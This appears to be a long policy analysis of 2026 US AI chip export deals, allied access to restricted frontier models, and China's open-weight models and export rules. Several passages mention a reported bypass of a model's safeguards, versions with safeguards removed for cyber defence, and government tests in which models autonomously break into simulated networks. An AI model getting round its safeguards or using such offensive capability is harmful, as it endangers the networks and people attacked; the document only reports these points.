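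Private interests may also have played a part. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the UAE royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. The purchase does not prove that anyone changed the rules in return. But we can ask here, as Wellerstein did about Pakistan, whose strategy counts when officials and the state have different interests.

In these deals the United States has also tried to keep the data centres under American control. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced chip exports to Qatar worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The deal covers 300,000 chips, up to 200,000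 of them for data centres in Qatar owned by American companies (Dow Jones, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, 2026). Qatar also signed an agreement on critical minerals (Arab News, *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, 2026).

American ownership of the chips has some of the same appeal as American custody of the nuclear bombs at European bases. It keeps the equipment under the control of someone Washington can order to stop. But a company is less able than an army to keep that control, because its staff and buildings are subject to local law and a host government that wanted the chips badly enough could seize them.

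### The AI stack and Pax Silica

Outside the Gulf, the Trump administration has tried to sell American AI as a package. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world", and officials then set up a programme to promote exports of the full AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. Customers that build their services on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones. The stated aim is an "enduring global alliance", and the United States would probably gain revenue and lasting influence.

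Many potential customers want to depend less on foreign suppliers. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts about 46 countries spending public money on some 135 projects to build their own AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged this wish in February 2026 when he offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, argues that the June 2026 order on models undercut the export programme by treating allies as adversaries. The order did not cover chips, but it gave buyers a reason to doubt every layer of the package.

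Pax Silica is a group of governments that the United States organised to protect the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to finished chips. Japan's ambassador signed its founding declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Early members included South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel, and Qatar and the UAE soon joined. The European Union and several European governments followed in June 2026. Kerry counts 24 member governments.

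Pax Silica members promise to cooperate on secure supply chains and to make "efforts to partner on strategic stacks". These commitments are broad, and membership does not guarantee a country a set number of chips or access to a model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the Europeans joined while Washington was restricting their access to the best American models. The stated purpose is resilience, but in practice the United States gets help reducing its reliance on China, while members get a place in the discussions and perhaps more sympathetic treatment later. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

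### Sales to China

Washington also lets Nvidia sell to China, which is the clearest evidence that alliances don't determine American chip policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips going to China and Macau, starting in January 2026.

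The conditions in the Federal Register mainly protect American customers and limit misuse. Exporters must show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers so that forbidden users can't rent the chips remotely. A company's shipments of any product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments of that product to American customers. If Nvidia sold a million of an eligible chip in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 in China, more than the whole Qatar deal, though these would be older chips than the ones going to the Gulf.

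Supporters usually argue that such sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. The government also has a financial interest, since Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. These reasons don't depend on friendly relations with China, which suggests that the administration regards chips partly as a commercial product that it can sell to a rival if they are far enough behind the best ones.

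### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on American chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence for the rental. The chips never entered China and their owner could cut off access at any time, but the customer kept the weights of any model it had trained.

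The bureau restricted this on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the Diffusion Rule's scale, counted across all linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

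The threshold is low, equal to about 760 H100s. If those chips ran at about 40% of their rated speed, they would need a little over five years to complete the 10^26 operations that defined an advanced model in the Diffusion Rule. The stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models, but a limit this low will also affect Chinese companies that rent chips for ordinary business. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, presumably to spare some of that business.

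The rule also extends licence requirements to five countries that could previously buy advanced chips freely: Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials justify this by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules. This standard resembles the test of whether a government knew about a transfer and could have stopped it.

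Being an American ally didn't keep a country off this list. Brazil and Thailand are both major non-NATO allies, a status Pakistan received in 2004, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. The UAE is a trading hub that also has diversion risks, as the bureau acknowledged when it relaxed the UAE's controls in July. The UAE may have been treated differently because its officials do more to stop smuggling, but it had also helped in a war and promised far more money.

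Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. There is a reasonable security argument for this exemption, since American regulators can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which must wait for licences, and officials may well have wanted both results.

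Much of the concern about diversion centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though Nvidia has since reappointed him. The scandal probably explains why the rule was issued in haste. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen the bureau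 issue a rule it hadn't written.

The bureau used the same document to repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Commerce can still restrict particular models, as it did in June, but there is no longer a general rule on which weights need an export licence, even though weights are much easier to copy than chips. Meanwhile, chips have become harder to send to several friendly countries.

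### The case for and against selling widely

One argument for selling chips widely is that countries that can't get American chips will eventually buy Huawei's, even if those are worse. Another is that sales give the United States lasting influence. This second argument is more convincing for chips than it was for the nuclear plants of the 1950s and 1960s, because chips become outdated within a few years. Israel needed little more from France once Dimona was running, but a country that wants to stay near the frontier in AI has to keep buying chips, and a cut-off would slow its progress without ending it.

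That influence also depends on whether Washington is willing to withhold chips. Licence-free approval makes that harder, as does a promise of a trillion dollars of investment, which the other government could withdraw in response. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks the arrangements with G42 and Humain would survive a change of leadership at Nvidia because they rest on agreements between governments. That stability is good for the companies, but it also means that American officials would strain diplomatic relations if they changed their minds.

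The usual argument against wide sales is that chips may be diverted, and the Megaspeed affair has strengthened it. In November Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass several bills on chip controls, and the Republican who chairs the House committee on China wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. But Congress has little direct power over individual sales because the executive branch grants the licences.

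War is another risk, because large clusters in the Gulf are within reach of Iranian missiles and drones. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the Iran conflict had not changed its plans there (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but its large commercial interest in selling chips may bias its view of the danger.

While supplies are short, every chip that goes abroad is one that an American company can't use at home. Officials evidently take this seriously, since they made China's purchases depend on American supply and promised that the UAE's would not slow construction in the United States. But the Gulf has the energy and money to build data centres, and American companies can use much of the computing power there. Sales to American-owned data centres abroad are therefore easier to defend than equally large sales to local owners, particularly if those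 owners also want Chinese customers.

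## Allied access to American frontier models in 2026

Foreign users lost access to the two newest Claude models in a single evening in June 2026. By contrast, an ally that has bought AI chips can keep using them after a dispute with the US. The US government later restored some access to the models, blocked more in September, and reportedly relented in October. It published very little about its rules, so much of what is known comes from company statements and anonymous officials.

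Allies had three kinds of access to American models, and they didn't gain or lose them together.

| Kind of access | Example | Who could get it | What an ally gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Claude Fable 5 | Any customer | A tool for everyday work |
| Restricted use for cyber defence | Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Organisations Anthropic approved, later with US government involvement | Time to fix weaknesses before attackers find them |
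| Testing before release | British tests of new models | Britain's AI Security Institute, by voluntary arrangement | Early warning of what a model can do |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards for general use, and Mythos has some of them removed, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

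### How allies got in

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023. Companies voluntarily let it test unreleased models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), so its access depends on their goodwill and on what the American government will tolerate.

Access for cyber defence began in April 2026. Anthropic thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for public release, so it offered the model to organisations that could use it to find flaws in important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million of free use. AISI also tested the model, which was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

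On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. By then, the first group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the South Korean company Samsung. Canada's government also got access that month, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, at about the same time.

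Anthropic had discussed the expansion with the US government for several weeks. So officials knew that foreign organisations would get a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, and they could have objected. The expansion was therefore American policy, at least in a weak sense, as well as a company's decision.

### The June order

On the day of the expansion, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It invited developers to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme was voluntary, and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial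 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, and three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government used a compulsory power anyway. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, presumably including the older Mythos Preview that some foreign defenders were using.

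The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the bypass minor. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry.

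Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The order made no exception for allies, so British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else, even though Britain's institute had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had similarly cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons research to which it had contributed.

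Allies may have lost access without being the target. Officials wanted a model withdrawn quickly, and export control law was probably the fastest tool they had. That law works by nationality, so it covered allies along with other foreigners, and on this view nobody had time to write exceptions.

That explanation fits the first two weeks better than it fits what followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. A source told Reuters that there were more than 100, including many of the largest US companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By then officials had had two weeks to choose who should get the model first, and they chose only American organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners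 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

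Lifting the export controls restored earlier access to Fable but not to Mythos 5, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes it as a return to the situation before the order. According to the company statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations, and Anthropic would "coordinate with the government" before extending it to foreign partners. Allied companies could therefore use Fable again while allied cyber defenders still waited for Mythos 5.

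The formal export control had ended, so the remaining barrier seems to have been Anthropic's commitment to coordinate with the US government, backed by the threat of a new order. An ally that wanted Mythos 5 had to persuade Anthropic, which then had to persuade the US government, because there was no published rule to satisfy or licence to apply for.

### A framework allies can't read

The June executive order called for a detailed framework for reviewing new models. The administration completed one in August but refused to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reconstructs parts of it from people briefed at the White House. Combined with the executive order, their account suggests a process like this:

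1. A developer asks the government whether a new model reaches a classified threshold for hacking ability.
2. If it does, the government may test it for up to 30 days. Company employees have limited access during this time, and the model sits in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
3. The government and the developer work together to choose trusted partners for early access.
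4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The third step matters most to allies, and it is the least clear. Axios' sources did not know which trusted partners would qualify, or whether foreign governments could be among them. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It might prevent allies from getting the models, or only delay their access.

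Secrecy makes this harder for an ally to manage. If a company is slow to offer a new model, the ally can't easily tell whether the American review is causing the delay or the company has its own reasons. The ally also can't improve its position by meeting a standard, as a country could under the old Diffusion Rule by promising to protect American chips. The government has reasonable grounds for classifying a hacking threshold, since publishing it could show attackers what the government is worried about, but that reasoning doesn't obviously apply to a list of allied governments.

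The framework also excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. In principle, an American company could publish a model's weights without this review, while a company with a closed model might have to wait before giving British testers access. The exclusion matters less in practice because the strongest American models are closed.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June order turned the framework into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. That is formally wrong, since a company can still release a model without asking the government. But any company that does so now knows the government can shut off its foreign customers within hours. Anthropic responded to that risk by promising to submit future frontier models for federal review before release.

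### British testers lose early access and regain it

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Later in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute did not get to test these models either, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

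Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and justified it by saying the developers were "American companies".

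It's unclear when the White House made the request. Some later accounts, including one in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, say Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of it. But Mythos 5.1 was already closed to the European Union on 10 September, two weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House made the request before it was reported, or Anthropic had held the model back under its earlier promise to coordinate with the government.

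The official's reason makes sense for a model like Mythos 5.1. A model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in American systems too, and the government may want those fixed before anyone else can look for them. The reason is weaker for the models released on 22 September. Foreigners could use those once they were on the market, so withholding them from the institute only denied British experts an earlier and closer look.

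The rule that Americans go first had not always applied to every new model. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with both the American government and AISI, apparently during the same weeks. The rule seems to date from the June executive order and the dispute that followed it.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to the newspaper's account, relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could again give the institute unreleased models. The White House and the two companies that Reuters approached did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports don't make clear whether Britain may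 now test at the same time as the Americans or must wait for them to finish. Both would be access before release, but waiting could leave Britain only a few days for its own tests.

Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. The administration was therefore becoming more willing to oversee AI in general, which may have helped Narayan's case. Britain had made no publicly known concession on regulation. The day after the story, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves, a position Trump has resisted.

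AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models got through it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences.

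The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer can do. They are better evidence of how much access Britain had than of how early it got that access. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra to the EU's cybersecurity agency by 10 September, so Britain could have received it well before the October reversal. The institute tested only OpenAI's models on this network and says it expects to test other companies' models in future.

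### Who holds the weights

There is no public evidence that any ally received the weights of an American frontier model in 2026. The three kinds of access described above all seem to have been hosted. The shutdown of 12 June supports this, because Anthropic could not have disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening if an allied government had been running its own copy.

AISI tested models that had no cyber safeguards, but it did not need the weights to do so. A company can remove safeguards from a hosted version and give one customer access to it.

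A secret transfer remains possible. American officials hid their help to France for about fifteen years, and copying a file is much harder to notice than exporting missile parts. But a transfer is unlikely given that in 2026 the American government asked companies to delay British testing of new models. It would have had little reason to let Britain keep one permanently. A copy in London would also increase the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that even the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

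Allies gained knowledge from their access, such as lists of flaws in their own software and an understanding of what the next models could do. This knowledge was useful, but it would become outdated quickly as new models appeared, and the allies would then need access again.

### Why Washington held back

American officials mostly cited national security. In June they worried that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia could misuse the models. The order, which RUSI quotes, concerned "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American security. On 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

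Ratcliffe's comparison to nuclear weapons explains very little about who got access. On the day he made it, the Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 for sale around the world, which no government has done with a nuclear weapon. Officials evidently thought the safeguards on the public version made a large difference. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is closer to what Ratcliffe described, and officials continued to withhold it from most foreigners.

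Fear of China and Russia also can't explain why British government testers had to wait in September. AISI already worked with unreleased models, and the sources describe no leak from it. A better explanation is that the US wanted to protect American systems first, which would be a reason to delay even a trustworthy ally. The delay would then end once the Americans finished their review, which is roughly what the official said.

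Trump's remarks suggest another motive. He told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". According to Kommersant, he also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Axios concluded that the White House now values allies for how they can help the United States win the AI race. If so, delaying their access to the best models reminds them that the United States owns the technology. But Trump's comments were general, and nobody has produced a document connecting them to the decision on British testing.

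Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government forced the company to do so. The dispute may explain why the June order was so abrupt, but it doesn't explain the wider policy. OpenAI had no comparable dispute, yet it also had to limit GPT-5.6 in June and received the same request about British testers in September.

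In *Locked Down*, the commentator Anton Leicht says there was less of a plan than the critics assume. He describes American officials shifting control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, but attributes many of the steps to hurried improvisation by companies and officials. Improvisation best explains the events of June, when the government allowed foreign access to Mythos on the 2nd and banned it on the 12th. By September officials had a settled preference for Americans to see new models first, but the quick reversal in October suggests they did not hold it very strongly where Britain was concerned.

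### What the delays cost Europe and Canada

The European Union waited longest for Mythos 5. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the model only in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the EU could not yet access.

Three months is a long time in cyber defence, because anyone with the newer model can find flaws that the defender doesn't know about. But a three-month-old Mythos 5 was probably still better than any open-weight model ENISA could have downloaded, given how far those models lag in cyber tasks.

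ENISA had a second American supplier. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while negotiating for Mythos. By September the agency also had GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition between American companies thus protected Europe from the worst effects of losing one model, but it would not help if Washington restricted all of their models at once, as it nearly did in late June.

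Canada's government had received access to Mythos only days before the June order. Rieger reports that, in response to the shutdown, some Canadian commentators wanted middle powers to secure guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, while others warned against relying on American technology at all. These aims conflict to some extent, since a country with guaranteed access has less reason to pay for an alternative.

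Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should have a say in the rules so that all of them apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Within weeks the UAE had much easier access to American chips. There is no public sign that it received similar treatment for restricted models, and Sharaf's request suggests that it had not been assured of such treatment when he spoke.

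### Plans for AI of their own

Europeans reacted sharply to the June order. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it proved the EU needed its own AI. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells models to customers who want an alternative to the big American developers, so he had a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

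War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. This risk is real, but the June shutdown may have been too short to test it. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models worked throughout. Businesses that had built services on Fable could switch to those more easily than to Chinese models. A longer ban, or several short ones, would give them more reason to choose a Chinese model.

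The EU complained, but it also tried to negotiate. It sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though Regnier insisted that European law was "not up for negotiation". The EU had joined Pax Silica a week before. Europe was still planning AI of its own, but these steps show that officials did not expect those plans to replace American models soon.

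Britain relied even more on diplomacy. After regaining early access, its government planned to use frontier AI to protect its own departments against cyberattacks, according to Butcher. Because frontier models are American, this would presumably make a future cut-off more damaging. British ministers seem to have judged that weaker defences now were more dangerous than dependence later. That choice is defensible given what AISI found in December, but it leaves Britain reliant on the US government's continued goodwill.

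How well an ally can protect itself by developing its own models depends on what it wants to protect. A model some months behind the frontier would be enough for ordinary public use, keeping offices and businesses running during a shutdown. A government could get one by supporting a domestic developer or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That might cost much less than competing at the frontier, where training depends on chips that Washington also controls.

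A fallback is less useful for cyber defence. If attackers have the best models, defenders with an older one will miss some of the flaws the attackers find. An ally's own model would help only if it were close to the frontier, or if the ally had no other model to use.

Pre-release testing is the hardest form of access for Britain to replace. AISI studies American models because British companies use them and attackers might misuse them. Testing a British frontier model would not show AISI what the next American model could do to a British network, so Britain would still need permission to test American models before release.

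## China's open-weight models and AI exports

Most of the strong models that an ally could run on its own computers during a dispute with Washington are Chinese. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu) publish open-weight models. The Chinese government also offers developing countries training and a place in a new AI organisation. China can offer far fewer AI chips, because its own companies don't have enough.

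### Models, chips and training

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular, with more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms by August 2026, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Hugging Face, an American website that hosts open models, counted about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models as a group had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026.

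Downloads are a poor measure of how much frontier AI China gives away. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, account for 83% of all downloads from the site, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Coding agents also generate some of the downloads, so the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of users.

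Known foreign users of Chinese open-weight models include Singapore's national AI programme, which built a model on Qwen. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, announced a model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within a day, a developer found the Chinese model's name in the software's logs. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese site ifeng, says the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters have also moved from American closed models to Chinese open ones. He thinks these companies feared their suppliers could raise prices, start competing with them or cut them off.

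The best Chinese models remain some months behind the American frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse on cyber tests than its high rank on general tests suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, placed it well below the newest frontier models. The leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The joint study dates from July, before OpenAI released the GPT-6 models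 that beat the British institute's hardest simulated network, so the gap in hacking may have widened again.

The shortage of chips is more severe. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of American computing power, that Chinese factories couldn't make enough chips, and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). At that ratio, Huawei would have to ship 140,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates to match the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025, and probably more, since those were among Nvidia's best. No Huawei export on that scale is publicly known, and any large one would leave Chinese developers with even fewer chips.

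China's training and cooperation programmes are newer. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners (Tan 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). There, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. The bank offered members loans they couldn't otherwise get, whereas the new organisation mainly offers access to models that non-members can also download. Membership therefore adds mostly training and, perhaps, easier access to technology that China doesn't publish.

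### Who gains from published weights

China secretly helped Pakistan, a fellow rival of India, develop nuclear weapons. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, however, Pakistan, India and the United States can all download them on the same day. China therefore can't use open release to favour a partner, and it can't take the weights back or track them once people have modified and shared them.

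Countries don't benefit equally from open-weight models because the largest ones need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 35 of them just to hold the model. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 18, but serving many people at once would take far more.

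A ministry in a poor country may lack the hardware that American cloud companies have to run China's best open models. The biggest gains from these models therefore go to well-equipped users, many of them in the United States or running American chips, while poorer countries mostly use small models. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing models does little harm to Chinese security, because most people can't run the largest ones at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, already has better ones.

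That reasoning is less reassuring when applied to crime. According to the British institute, Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access, and a criminal can rent the hardware to run it.

### What companies decide

Chinese companies decide for themselves whether to release their models' weights, and their choices vary. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Zhipu's flagship was also closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Zhipu's leaders that an open model could make them famous and still bring in business. One Zhipu director said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning hosted access to a Chinese model. Baidu had also kept its models closed, but it began to release the weights of some flagships (Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*).

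Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing its strongest models more than once. It published most Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from hosting. Alibaba then kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, but resumed publishing its top model with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba now asks outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does.

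The Chinese government could stop any of these releases, and Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases count as state policy if the test is whether the government knew about a transfer and could have stopped it. The case for calling them state policy is also stronger than for most American model transfers, because Xi has publicly encouraged openness. But Xi encouraged a practice that companies had already adopted rather than starting it, and Cheung and Wang, who call open weights part of a national strategy, cite no case in which officials told a company to publish.

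### What Beijing restricts

Beijing tightened its control over AI companies and specialists during much of 2026. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials also investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad, and that in June they tightened the rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. It also reports that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI specialists at private companies.

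The commerce ministry then discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July. Such limits might work like those the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May. Developers would file a notice for basic open-source technology, undergo a security review for frontier technology, and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security.

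On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained them in an article on 华尔街见闻, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. The draft sets thresholds such as more than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, exceed the parameter threshold.

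| Kind of export | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through websites, apps and other software | No control |
| Technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishing restricted technology | Automatic licence |
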